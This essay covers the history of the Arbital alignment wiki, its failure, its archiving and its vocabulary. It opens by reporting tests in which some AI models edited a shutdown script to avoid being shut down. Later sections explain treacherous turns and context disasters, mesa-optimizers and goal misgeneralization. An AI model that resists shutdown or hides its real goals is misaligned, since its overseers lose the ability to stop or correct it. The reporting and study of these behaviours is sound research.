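In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, it warned the model that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could find and edit the script that carried out the shutdown. Palisade had told the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's Codex-mini prevented it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. In later tests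 with more models and different wordings, the rate was as high as 97%. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

The models had also been told to finish the problems, so they may have been confused about which instruction took priority. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clear statement that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance they had seen disappeared. A desire to survive is therefore an unlikely explanation for those runs. The result is less reassuring about corrigibility, because Arbital's argument doesn't depend on such a desire. An agent determined to finish its task has enough reason to keep itself running, and people who need to stop an AI in a hurry may not have worded their instructions perfectly.

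These experiments tested only whether a model would leave an existing shutdown script alone, not whether it would include one when writing control software for heavy machinery.

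## Why the platform stalled

Arbital's founders hoped it might become the next Wikipedia, but at its busiest it had about a dozen regular writers. *Arbital postmortem*, which LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* lists under January 30, 2018, is the fullest account of what went wrong. Andreev wrote it from memory, mostly about events at least a year old, and warned that some of them might be slightly out of order. Yudkowsky, Rogstad and Zolayvar reviewed it, but the opinions are his own.

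### Building for one user

Andreev turned the idea down in 2014 but took it up in January 2015. He expected to write code for a few months and then show a simple version to possible users. The date kept slipping as he learned how much Yudkowsky had in mind. In April he showed people what he had, and they told him it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them. He suspected that they couldn't see the whole plan, which he only began to grasp that summer. Explanations were only the first of its five parts. A later part was a rating system that people could not cheat, which might replace the business review site Yelp. Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document describing the design and why it was needed.

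Andreev and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to involve users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from the response. Yudkowsky thought users could not give meaningful feedback until they had the product in front of them, and that he could judge the design without them. He also said he could bring in users as soon as the product was ready. Meanwhile, Andreev built a question-and-answer system, which he couldn't test because there was nobody to ask questions, and a way for people to have their own private version of the site.

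The startup investor Paul Graham has written that a company can begin by building for a single user. Andreev thought this worked only if that user relied heavily on the product and resembled the users the company wanted later. He later concluded that Yudkowsky met neither condition. Even Yudkowsky didn't use some of the features he had asked for, and hardly anyone else writes explanations as long and complex as his. The closest group Andreev could think of was college textbook writers.

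At the end of 2015 the company opened a private beta for MIRI. Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016), a post on the company blog, called the reception very positive and told readers to expect more alignment writing from MIRI. But Andreev, who had been excited that somebody besides Yudkowsky would finally use the site, remembered that other people at MIRI took many months to start and then did so slowly.

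### Mathematics, then debate

Yudkowsky made the first public announcement in spring 2016, with a guide to Bayes's rule as the showpiece. The company gave the guide's readers a short survey and published the results in Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*. Of those who answered, 77% wanted to learn other topics in the same way, and 90% said they would definitely or probably send the guide to a friend. Only 62% felt they had understood the site's core features. Andreev was never sure how much the features contributed to the positive response, because readers may simply have liked Yudkowsky's writing.

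The same blog post made mathematics an official subject alongside alignment, and mathematics became the main subject after Rogstad and Zolayvar joined. The team held a writing party and gathered volunteers in a chat channel with help from Eric Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community. At the peak, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. Andreev did not remember the number of readers but estimated around 50 to 200 a day. Most of them came through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes's theorem, so the rest of the site had attracted very few readers.

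Much of the programming went into requisites, the system that was supposed to assemble a path through the pages for each reader. The team had only about 30 pages to try it on. Yudkowsky was never satisfied with the result, and Andreev came to think they should have stopped working on it once it was good enough. With more pages by more writers, the team would have been able to answer many of the questions they were arguing about.

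In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team's three full-time members concluded that things weren't going well and decided to run the product themselves. They had followed Yudkowsky's design for about a year and a half, relying on him to tell them what to build and how. He often overruled them, always with a decent reason, but this left them unable to predict what he would want next, and he wasn't in the office to ask.

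After roughly a month of deliberation, the team moved on to debate. In January 2016 Andreev had noted that this part of the plan existed only as a basic comment system. The new design centred on claims, pages that each stated one proposition. Readers could give the probability that a claim was true or mark how far they agreed with it, and bloggers could reuse the same claim in different posts. The team had ruled out a tree of arguments and rebuttals almost from the start, because trees are hard to read and maintain.

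Their audience was now the community around LessWrong, which was in decline. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, published in December, Andreev and Bruylant (2016) offered Arbital as the community's new meeting place. They said it would eventually need something like the combined features of Reddit, Wikipedia, StackExchange and the core of Facebook. They had three experienced engineers and enough money for at least a year. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point stop accepting new writing and Arbital would officially replace it.

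### The split and Arbital 2.0

Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he came back, he no longer believed in the debate product, but Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with it. They considered running two projects side by side, but Rogstad and Zolayvar both left, and Andreev went on alone.

His new plan, Arbital 2.0, was a blogging site that he compared to Tumblr for mathematicians. He had concluded that people mostly keep doing what they already do, and some mathematicians were already blogging with software that handled formulas badly. Each writer would have several channels on different subjects, so readers could follow a writer's posts on mathematics without seeing the ones on politics. Once the site had enough users, he planned to return to explanations, debate and the rest of the original list. He emailed more than 100 mathematical bloggers,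 and a good number replied enthusiastically.

Some readers of *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev's announcement of the change, doubted the last step. One pointed to Medium, a blogging site that had recently laid off about a third of its staff while trying to work out what had become of its original vision. Others expected any site that needed a mass audience to end up optimizing for clicks. These doubts were never tested, because Andreev burned out again that summer with the software about 70% finished. He was mostly unable to work on it for the rest of the year and then gave up.

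### Whether leaving alignment was a mistake

The team had moved to mathematics because it feared that a site about AI safety alone would lack standing. By 2018 Andreev thought this reason no longer held, since AI safety and MIRI's research had become more accepted. He wrote that if he ever worked in this area again, he would go back to the original idea of a site where Yudkowsky and others could explain AI safety.

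The fear may still have been reasonable in 2016, when the subject had less standing. But it mattered more for a company trying to replace Wikipedia, which needs the general public's trust, than for a reference work for a few hundred researchers, which needs only their respect. Andreev could have looked close by for the first users of such a reference work. He later wished he had pushed to move the Agent Foundations forum, a discussion site for research like MIRI's, onto Arbital.

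MIRI's staff hardly used Arbital for months, even though they knew the subject, knew Yudkowsky and had access before the public did. This is the best evidence that a site devoted to alignment would have struggled too. Still, staying with alignment would have kept the company on the one subject that already had a committed writer.

The alignment pages also had few readers, partly because few people knew about them. One reader of the postmortem searched LessWrong for links to them and found none outside the site's little-read wiki. Another thought Yudkowsky could have had 10 or 100 times as many readers by sharing his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month. This reader supposed that he was deliberately keeping people away from an unfinished product. If so, the low traffic is weak evidence that people didn't want to read about alignment.

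### Many readers, few writers

Andreev thought the platform stalled mainly because almost nobody would write the intuitive explanations that almost everyone wanted to read. He found the same problem with debates. People told him they would love a better place to argue, but he eventually realized that they imagined somebody else doing the work. He said he could hardly blame them, since he didn't want to do it either.

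Several commenters thought he could have found this out with far less effort. One with experience of startups listed the assumptions behind Arbital and a quick test for each. Asking people to write something before the product was built would test whether they would write for free. Putting one guide on a simple website, which might take a week of work, would test whether readers liked the format.

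Andreev's preferred remedy was to print detailed pictures of the planned screens and show them to people. He never did this, partly because a working version always seemed to be only a month or two away. It probably would have helped with the design, but it would not have revealed the shortage of writers, because people could be enthusiastic about the pictures without agreeing to write anything. The survey of Bayes readers had the same weakness, because it covered whether they wanted more guides but not whether they would write one.

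In 2016, for example, the team asked the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan to contribute. He said he would think about it, but made only a few small edits. In a comment on the postmortem, he explained that he had felt some mild social pressure to be enthusiastic and had been worse at noticing what bothered him back then.

Yuan did write mathematics for strangers on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and found it almost too addictive. Each question gave him a topic and showed him what had confused the reader, and the person who asked would thank him or vote for his answer. Writing for Arbital seemed to him more like writing for Wikipedia, where he would have to pick the subject, guess at the audience and get little credit from anyone he helped.

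He also disliked the modular format. If he wrote a few pages in a longer sequence, his explanations would depend on other people's pages, which he had not checked, and would have to fit the way those people presented the subject. If he wrote the whole sequence, he would have to keep track of everything an imaginary reader had learned so far. He would have found it easier to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

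Yuan was giving his time to a rival site for free, so his comment explains more than a general reluctance to work. It also suggests that the question-and-answer system Andreev built for Arbital in 2015 was a good feature that came at the wrong time. It would have given writers like Yuan a real person to help if anyone had been there to ask questions. But one mathematician's reasons may not be typical, and he was reconstructing them more than a year later.

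Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had designed incentives for writers from the start and that the team had not built them in time. He added that he had never thought any version of the site was ready to attract many users, and that he had told the others so. One reader found it curious that the team had put off such an important part for years.

The company could also have paid its writers. Andreev considered this but thought it would not work on a large scale, since a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. A reader suggested paying only for a first batch, to attract volunteers. At $50 an hour, 100 explanations would have cost $50,000, a sixth of what the company raised. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether a well-stocked site attracts more writers, although good writers might have charged more than $50 an hour.

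### Closed doors and a vague invitation

Readers often blamed Arbital itself for the shortage of contributors. At the start of 2016 Arbital promised a public launch by the end of March, but by spring it had moved the date to the end of April. In December Andreev and Bruylant announced another closed beta, saying they would admit a few people at a time. When *What's up with Arbital?* appeared in 2017, several readers believed they still needed an invitation. One asked how the team could run an invitation-only site with little publicity and then conclude that people didn't want to contribute.

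Andreev said that anyone could open an account and start a blog, though the blog's owner had to approve visitors' comments. The team had worried about trolls, which he now thought was premature. Pages could also take 30 seconds to load. A reader with a fast computer described a blank page for about ten seconds, after which the browser froze for ten more. One person preferred to reply to an Arbital post on Facebook because Facebook had a text box.

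But closed access explains the failure of debate better than the failure of mathematics. Arbital's guide for authors, from the summer of 2016, encouraged readers to change anything they thought they could improve. For mathematics, the team approached forums and many individuals, though not through LessWrong, and Yudkowsky promoted the work on Facebook. For debate, they contacted only a few people, because they hadn't decided what the debates should look like. Andreev also argued that these people already blogged a lot and were quite excited about the platform, so less interested people would presumably have done even less.

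He accepted that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, but couldn't say when. He thought the larger problem was that they had never settled what users should do once they arrived. One reader of the postmortem still had only a vague idea of what Arbital was on reaching the second chapter. Andreev admitted that for a long time the team had no good short description of it, which made it hard to interest people and to decide which features mattered. Rogstad asked in a note on Arbital's page about its scope whether people would find the project more believable if it claimed only to be the best place for intuitive explanations of mathematical concepts, rather than for learning mathematics in general.

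In 2017 the team also missed a chance to recruit a volunteer, who offered to start slowly on set theory and analysis if somebody would persuade them. Andreev, who was already planning the next product, replied that he wasn't into persuading people but that the volunteer was welcome to write. Nobody on the team liked recruiting, and Andreev later thought they had needed someone whose only job was to do it.

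### Money, leadership and exhaustion

The commenter with startup experience was most surprised that the postmortem left out how Arbital would make money. Andreev replied that they had planned to make a lot of money, but that the steps between what they were building and any income were too indirect. Andreev and Bruylant had described their best current strategy as building something valuable, getting many users and then looking for a way to charge for it.

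Andreev said the team broke up over its direction, a few months after announcing it had a year's funding, and that he stopped because he couldn't work. A shortage of money therefore does not seem to have stopped the company. The lack of a business plan did more harm indirectly. A company that takes investors' money usually has to aim for enormous growth. Andreev and Bruylant wrote that they meant to grow "very very large", and a modest reference site for one field would not have met that goal. The same commenter thought Arbital was a poor match for this kind of funding and should not have raised it.

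Andreev also blamed the way the team made decisions. Yudkowsky was officially an adviser, but he had the final say on the product until the summer of 2016, which Andreev said was unusual for an adviser to a startup. After that, the three others shared the responsibility and discussed every detail at length, which slowed them down. Andreev came to believe, perhaps rightly, that each area of a company needs one person in charge. But the way the team made decisions can't explain much of the stall, because the shortage of writers began under Yudkowsky's leadership and continued after it ended. Andreev also estimated that better priorities would have sped up development by about 25%, but the product would still have gone unused.

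Burnout is a similarly incomplete explanation, since Andreev seems to have lost his energy at least partly because the project was failing. He first burned out after the mathematics had stalled and while the debate product was already moving slowly. Burnout did end Arbital 2.0 before anyone could use it, and without it the company might have lasted longer.

### What other sites did differently

Wikipedia challenges the idea that people won't write reference works for free. Its contributors also choose their own subjects, write for strangers and get little credit from readers. One commenter remarked that the arguments about Arbital would seem to prove Wikipedia impossible if it didn't already exist.

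The seventh registered user of Czech Wikipedia thought that people misunderstand how Wikipedia works. He said that most of it is written by a dedicated community with its own hierarchy, duties and rewards. Editors work alongside other committed people, see them improve their pages, and gain influence and sometimes real power. Much of his early work was translating rules and setting up ways to resolve disputes. He saw almost no thinking about community in the Arbital postmortem. Andreev mostly agreed, but replied that Bruylant had worked on it part-time.

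A Wikipedia article is also easier to begin. Someone can add one fact or correct one error in a minute, and other commenters suspected that many new editors join because errors annoy them. But an explanation is of little use until it is clear and complete. When it started, Wikipedia also had less competition for people's attention and required fewer citations. Andreev thought Facebook and similar sites had since taken most of the free time people might have spent on something like Arbital.

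Wikipedia's later competitors did badly even with far more money. Google launched Knol, a site for articles by named experts, in July 2008, and *Wikipedia & Knol* judged it dead within six months. It failed even faster than Citizendium, another attempt to improve on Wikipedia. Someone who had been involved in Citizendium thought the main difference was that Wikipedia made it easy for anyone to take part.

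Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, also arrived late, opening in the same year as Knol, but it succeeded. Andreev credited easy contributions, instant feedback, good community management and a focus on exactly one problem. Its founders were also famous among programmers, which helped them find the first users. A reader objected that Yudkowsky was famous too. Nearly everyone the reader knew in a technical subject at their university, outside America, had heard of his Harry Potter fan fiction, but Arbital had no way of turning that audience into writers.

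The revival of LessWrong is the closest comparison, because it drew on the same community at almost the same time. In early 2017, Andreev concluded that most of its members would not put serious effort into improving online debate. A year later, the new LessWrong pleasantly surprised him, and he counted it as some evidence against his view. He still thought few of them would do the slower work of building detailed models together, especially without their names attached. The new site mostly needed people to write posts and comments, which they had long been willing to do. Its success therefore supports his reasoning behind Arbital 2.0, that a site should start with what people already do. It also weakens the idea that the community was simply too lazy to save Arbital.

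### The design nobody finished

One commenter argued that people had found Yudkowsky's idea difficult and so had never really tried it. Andreev partly agreed. He estimated that the team had built about 15% of what the 55-page document described, and that explaining even that much precisely would take 200 pages. He doubted that anyone else could complete it, because the exact design was in Yudkowsky's head. Oliver Habryka, who had also worked at Arbital, wrote that even after the documents and several long conversations, people kept proposing things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas.

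Another reader thought that a 55-page specification should not leave people confused, and that someone who can't write a clear one shouldn't run a software project. A third asked why Yudkowsky's judgment about online communities deserved so much weight. The first LessWrong had also followed his plans, and by then he no longer wanted to use it. Others replied that the site had produced excellent writing for years and declined because nobody maintained it.

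Yudkowsky's promise to bring in users once the product was ready was also never tested. Andreev expected that getting it ready would have taken a long time, but acknowledged that doing so might have been the better path. Incentives for writers might have solved the problem Yuan described, or they might just as easily have become another elaborate feature that nobody used, like several before them.

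Andreev's memory is not always reliable on these questions. He wrote in 2018 that becoming the new LessWrong had not exactly been the team's intention, but in a December 2016 announcement he and Bruylant had predicted that Arbital would officially replace it. Another version of that announcement said that replacing LessWrong was not an explicit goal, so the team may have been undecided. Rogstad and Zolayvar approved Andreev's 2018 text, but their reasons for wanting to continue appear only in his summary. He also didn't say how many people the team had asked to write or how many did, so it is hard to tell whether the team invited too few people or asked too much of them.

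## How the pages were preserved

When Andreev gave up on Arbital at the end of 2017, its pages stayed online, but the site slowly stopped working. Around 2018 Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, asked for a copy of the site's data. The people running it said this was too difficult. In 2019 another user, Emma Borhanian, called the site unusably slow and hard to search.

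The site failed gradually. A visitor proposed changes to the front page in September 2019, and Bensinger rewrote the definition of a pivotal act in November 2021. By February 2025, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, nobody could log in or open a new account, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. Authors could therefore no longer correct their own work.

### The 2019 copies

Borhanian, who posts on LessWrong as emmab, got around the problem by scraping the site, using a program to fetch and save its pages. The first scrape was a set of plain web pages that people could download and read without Arbital. Stevens, who had asked for the data but had not bothered to scrape the site, was grateful. One reader noticed that Yudkowsky's dialogue about Solomonoff induction was missing. Arbital was returning an error for that page, so for a while the reader could not open it in either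 place.

A second scrape had restored the dialogue by the end of June 2019. In *Arbital Scrape V2*, emmab listed other repairs, including better formatting of formulas, working links between pages and more of the missing pages. The new scrape also had a few interactive demonstrations. The package contained the scraping program, but Borhanian had added a line to stop it from downloading everything again and asked people not to do so without good reason. They could still rebuild the pages from the included raw data.

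For the same reason, Borhanian at first kept the program off GitHub, a site for sharing software, but published it there under two permissive licences after finding out what licence Arbital had. After that, the pages did not depend on one failing server.

Another LessWrong user put the scrape online at Obormot as a static mirror, a copy that people can browse but not edit. GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for LessWrong and the EA Forum, also offers Arbital's pages, and by the end of June 2019 it was showing the second scrape. The mirror and the viewer therefore seem to come from the same download, so matching wording in the two doesn't independently confirm what a page on Arbital said.

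### What the copies kept and lost

The text survived well. After the second scrape, the host of the Obormot mirror confirmed that the formulas worked. Each page there shows its author, dates and original address, with comments underneath. Some formatting is broken, such as a link about satisficers that appears as raw code in Yudkowsky's list of open problems in task AGI. Ryan Carey commented under the same list that the strawberry diagrams are unavailable. The mirror doesn't allow comments, so the diagrams must have gone missing on Arbital itself.

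Lenses, Arbital's alternative versions of a page, survive on the GreaterWrong mirror as separate pages, without the menu for choosing between them. A commenter on the 2025 announcement wrote that the mirror also lacks the claims that readers could assign probabilities to, but still called it a very good resource for linking.

One reader of the first scrape thought it fit their existing view that Arbital's special features had never added more than about 30% to the value of the writing. That figure is a guess, but the view seems about right for the alignment pages, which hardly used those features. The guide to Bayes's rule probably lost more in the scrape, because it was supposed to choose a route for each reader.

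The raw data contains more than the copied pages show. Its record for Andreev's front page includes 2,591 views, the names of all 25 people who liked the page, and the names of eight people who edited it or proposed edits. The mirror credits only Andreev. The record also has a field for votes, but the page never received any. A dated log of who changed what includes the edit proposals of September 2019, so Borhanian must have downloaded at least some pages again after June.

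But the field for earlier versions is empty. The log shows, for example, that Bruylant reworded a passage in July 2016 to explain what was bad about closed platforms, but not the previous wording.

The mirror also ranks pages by likes. In the *By Likes* list, *The rocket alignment problem* ranks just below the front page. It imagines people talking about space travel the way they talk about AI. Readers can no longer add likes, so the ranking shows which pages Arbital's own users liked.

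### The move to LessWrong

In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong instead of trying to keep the old site running. They also redesigned LessWrong's own wiki to support many of Arbital's features. They rebuilt lenses as tabs, let authors write several summaries of a page again, and brought back redlinks, which are links to pages that nobody has written yet. Claims were easy to restore because LessWrong once had an almost identical feature for predictions.

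The import also restored likes, with the names of the people who gave them, and these now determine the order of pages in LessWrong's directory of concepts. That order is a poor guide to what people valued on Arbital. Soon after the import, one of the people who had rated the pages wrote that much of the score came from just two raters.

The team imported guides, paths, requisites (records of what a reader needs to know first) and some other features in limited, read-only form. These features still partly work on the old pages, but authors cannot use them for new ones. Arbital's personal reading routes therefore survive mainly as a record of how its authors arranged their pages.

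Lenses now also help with an old problem of wikis, deciding which edits to accept, according to a comment under the announcement. Someone who could write a much better Wikipedia article has to replace the existing one, and its author will probably try to undo the change. On LessWrong, that person can write a new lens and leave the old text alone. Because the site sorts lenses by likes, a popular new one can eventually take the original's place. Several readers found the word "lens" confusing and suggested "version" or "perspective".

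The team invited people to improve stubs and unfinished pages, but held changes to the best imported pages to a higher standard, especially those written in a single author's voice. This seems sensible for pages that people read partly to find out what Yudkowsky thought. It also makes the alignment pages more like an archive now than a wiki that anyone can rewrite.

Commenting on the imported pages was awkward at first. One reader who wanted to dispute an argument clicked the comment button, which hid the article and asked for proposed changes to the page. The person who replied agreed that the design needed work, but defended making comments less prominent on wiki pages because many comments go out of date.

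The team also planned to redirect old Arbital links to the matching pages on LessWrong. They wanted Yudkowsky's approval first, and thought that getting it might require substantial changes to the new pages. They hoped to finish within a few weeks but set no firm date, and it is unclear whether the redirect now works. Someone with a dead link can search for the page's title or for the short name at the end of the link, such as "taskagi_open_problems". The Obormot mirror prints the original address at the top of each page, so readers can easily check that they have the right one.

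### The reading list

The alignment pages had never had a set reading order, so the team published one with the import. According to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, they chose about twenty pages that they found engaging and valuable, then ordered them based partly on their own taste and partly on feedback from paid test readers. They tried to put the most appealing pages near the top, as long as anyone reading from the beginning would not miss a major prerequisite.

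The published list has 38 entries in two tiers of 19. The first tier, presumably the original selection, is for pages that read well. The second is for pages that are just as careful but harder or of narrower interest. Seven entries are about mathematics, probability, economics or Arbital itself. The other 31 cover roughly a sixth of the alignment pages. *Advanced agent properties* appears in both tiers.

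According to a note, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or its order. A newcomer could easily mistake the list for Yudkowsky's own account of what is most important. It leaves out *Task-directed AGI*, even though the page on pivotal acts, in the first tier, is largely about what such an AI could be used for. It also puts mild optimization 14th and edge instantiation, the problem that mild optimization is meant to solve, 30th, so the order suits someone looking for a good read better than someone trying to follow the argument.

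The list's short descriptions are not always reliable either. One describes utility indifference as a proposed solution to the hard problem of corrigibility, but that method only removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown and is not meant to make the agent see itself as unfinished. The Arbital pages themselves are a better source for quotations.

### Citing a page that has changed

Because the pages kept changing, a 2018 essay that correctly called a catastrophe "pivotal" may look mistaken to someone who checks it against the current page.

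The best way to check is to open the page's revision history on LessWrong and find the version that was current when the essay appeared. The history includes drafts from Arbital's early years that are missing from the 2019 copies. The page's date can also help. A stub by Yudkowsky (2016) about telling a task AGI what to do next still shows March 24, 2016, as its last update, so moving the page did not reset the date.

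Comparing the wording with one of the 2019 copies can then reveal errors that the import introduced, because Borhanian made those copies years earlier. On the page about category theory, for instance, a reader found a plural that seemed to have lost its "s", probably because the import had replaced the link's text with the title of the linked page. A small difference like this is more likely to be a technical fault than a deliberate change. If a whole sentence differs, the revision history should show who changed it and when.

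The 2019 copies show only what a page said when Borhanian downloaded it, so they cannot be used to verify a sentence that its author had deleted by then. The only way to check LessWrong's history for such a sentence may be to find it quoted in somebody else's work.

A careful citation gives the author, the page's title at the time and the date of the revision. If the page has several lenses, the citation should also link directly to the right one, because likes can change which lens comes first. Saving a copy of the text is also a good idea. The history pages need JavaScript to load, so a simple saved copy of one, such as the Alignment Forum's history of *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, can contain little more than a title.

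### Arbital text in datasets

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) also copied Arbital pages into a collection of roughly 54 million words of writing on alignment for their paper, *Understanding AI alignment research*. The collection includes 223 articles from Arbital, 227 from LessWrong's wiki and 132 from Stampy, a wiki that answers questions about AI safety. The paper does not identify the Arbital articles, but their number is close to the size of the alignment section, so most of them probably came from there.

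Kirchner and colleagues wrote that they had used an export option on the website to get the wiki pages. This is surprising for Arbital, given what its operators had told Stevens, but their sentence covers all three wikis and may not be exact about each.

The researchers did not use the Arbital pages in their main analysis, which sorted research into five groups using only papers and posts from the Alignment Forum. But they did use the collection to further train GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to write short summaries of alignment articles. So at least one model, an early prototype, has apparently learned from Arbital's text.

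Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the Stampy wiki, maintain a later version of the collection. Its page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists Arbital among the sources and gives a total of 14,271 documents, but no separate count for Arbital. In the file list of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the Arbital file is 3.72 megabytes, compared with 80.2 for the Alignment Forum and 56.4 for selected posts from LessWrong. By file size, Arbital makes up less than 1% of the collection. Its file holds at most about 600,000 words, assuming six characters per word.

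The dataset's page warns anyone training a model on the data that the LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk. It has no such warning about Arbital, but the same caution probably applies there, since Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages.

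## Which Arbital terms entered the field's vocabulary

Arbital's terms may have spread much further than its pages, because researchers can pick up a term without seeing the page where it began. Arbital's writers coined some terms, such as "nearest unblocked strategy", and wrote new definitions for existing ones, such as "corrigibility". They also described problems that others later studied under different names.

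| Term | Earliest known use | Arbital page | Later or related name | Standing in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 2014, at MIRI | March 2015 | None | Standard, though people disagree about its scope |
| Corrigibility | May 2014, on Facebook | 2015–17 | None | Well known, and in the titles of new papers |
| Task-directed AGI | Arbital; Bostrom's "genie" is older | By December 2015 | Instruction-following AGI | The idea survives in proposals for AI that only serves its users |
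| Pivotal act | Arbital, as "pivotal event" | 2015 | None | In use, but often misunderstood |
| Mild optimization | By March 2016 | By March 2016 | Soft optimization | Researchers test similar methods against reward hacking |
| Edge instantiation | Arbital; Bostrom's "perverse instantiation" is older | 2015–17 | Reward hacking, which is broader | Researchers mostly use the newer name |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | Arbital | 2015–17 | Reward bias substitution, for a similar effect | The problem recurs with learned rewards |
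| Goodhart's Curse | Arbital, from two older terms | 2015–17 | Over-optimization | The idea is active in work on reward models |
| Context disaster | Arbital | 2015–17 | Misgeneralization, a partial match | LessWrong explains it by the newer name |
| Optimization daemon | Arbital; the idea dates from 2003 or earlier | March 2016 | Mesa-optimizer | The newer name has replaced it |

A date of 2015–17 means only that the page comes from Arbital's active years. Some terms credited to Arbital may be older, since Yudkowsky could have used them in conversation first.

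Arbital's definitions did not always become the standard ones. Its page on corrigibility listed different conditions from MIRI's earlier paper, but later researchers have mostly measured their proposals against the paper's conditions. People kept Arbital's term "pivotal act" but often ignored its definition.

### From optimization daemons to mesa-optimizers

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Optimization daemons*, dated March 2016, starts with natural selection, which favours genes that get copied. In one case, selection was strong enough to produce brains that could make their own plans. At first, their goals went along with having descendants. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew rapidly, and their goals stopped matching the spread of their genes. Yudkowsky called humans "daemons" of natural selection.

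He worried that an AGI could accidentally produce a daemon while heavily optimizing one of its internal systems. In his example, a daemon takes over the AGI to maximize something that was once correlated with the amount of free memory.

Wherever an AI was optimizing something, Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four safeguards:

- The optimization is reliably too weak to produce a daemon.
- The system under optimization is too simple to contain one.
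- The AI understands the danger well enough to avoid building separate reasoning systems.
- Any reasoning system that the AI does build shares all its goals and safety properties.

He thought the first condition seemed to hold for every system of the time, although nobody could be sure. As an example of the second, he guessed that a three-layer neural network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon, however hard anyone trained it.

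According to LessWrong's old wiki entry *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list in December 2003. The entry also lists two posts that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. In one, she asked whether daemons were a problem for ideal agents, and in the other, she suggested that maximally efficient agents would probably have an "anti-daemon immune system".

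Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea to the training of neural networks. Training searches through possible versions of a network for one that scores well, so they called the training process the base optimizer. The resulting network may itself search through possible plans for ones that serve some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek prefix meant as the opposite of "meta". Its objective is one that produced good scores in training, not one its programmers chose.

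Suppose programmers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching a door. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score equally well either way. If the programmers then put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues used this gap to divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making a mesa-optimizer's own objective match the training objective. Programmers could solve outer alignment and still fail at inner alignment.

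"Risks from Learned Optimization" cites Arbital's page in a footnote, calling its framework potentially misleading and expressing the hope of replacing it. The paper objects that the word "daemon" came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made software sound too much like a person. It also warns that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, if the network works by searching, and not a smaller agent that emerges inside it. Arbital's daemon could be such an inner agent, so the new term also changed the idea.

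"Risks from Learned Optimization" still used human evolution to illustrate mesa-optimization, although it cautioned that the comparison would probably not survive close scrutiny. One later critic pointed out that humans might not meet the paper's definition of a mesa-optimizer, because presumably no part of the brain contains an explicit objective that the rest works to maximize.

LessWrong's editors adopted the new vocabulary. The edit history of LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* shows that they rewrote the old entry on daemons, calling humans "mesa-optimizers" instead of "optimization daemons" and making the 2019 paper the main reference. The current entry still mentions Arbital's page as earlier work. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), which explained the subject to a general audience, relied mainly on Hubinger and colleagues.

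### Context disaster and misgeneralization

Arbital's *Context disaster* page still includes a request for a better name. The page responds to an argument, summarized by John Danaher, that developers can make sure an AI is friendly by testing it thoroughly in a restricted environment before release.

A context disaster happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak or confined, then behaves badly when it has more intelligence or freedom. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing samples from a barrel. Someone who draws many samples from barrel A learns what else is probably in barrel A, but learns about barrel B only if the two barrels are alike. The weak or confined AI is one barrel, and the same AI with more intelligence or freedom is another. Yudkowsky wrote that people who expect alignment to be difficult think a context disaster should surprise us at about level 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

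Yudkowsky divided the likely causes into three groups. An AI may find harmful options it didn't have before. It may hide its real preferences until nobody can stop it, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Or intense optimization may make some part of the AI behave strangely for another reason, which Yudkowsky called "revving into the red".

Yudkowsky partly formalized the first two. Let V be the value of an outcome to people, with 0 being the value of never running the AI. The AI chooses whichever available policy scores highest on its own utility function. The expected V of that policy is above 0 while the AI has few options, but falls below 0 once it has more.

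The two cases differ in what the AI expects at the start. Suppose the programmers expect their AI to produce a V of 10. In the first case, the AI also expects its present policy to be good for people, and it discovers the harmful plan only later. In a treacherous turn, the AI already expects the eventual result to be, say, −1,000. Testing the AI's behaviour would not distinguish the two cases, because it behaves well in both.

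The LessWrong team says in its reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, that people would now call a context disaster "misgeneralization". The translation is helpful, but the two ideas only partly overlap.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It seemed to have learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

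Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the designers have to know which feature to vary. In another experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

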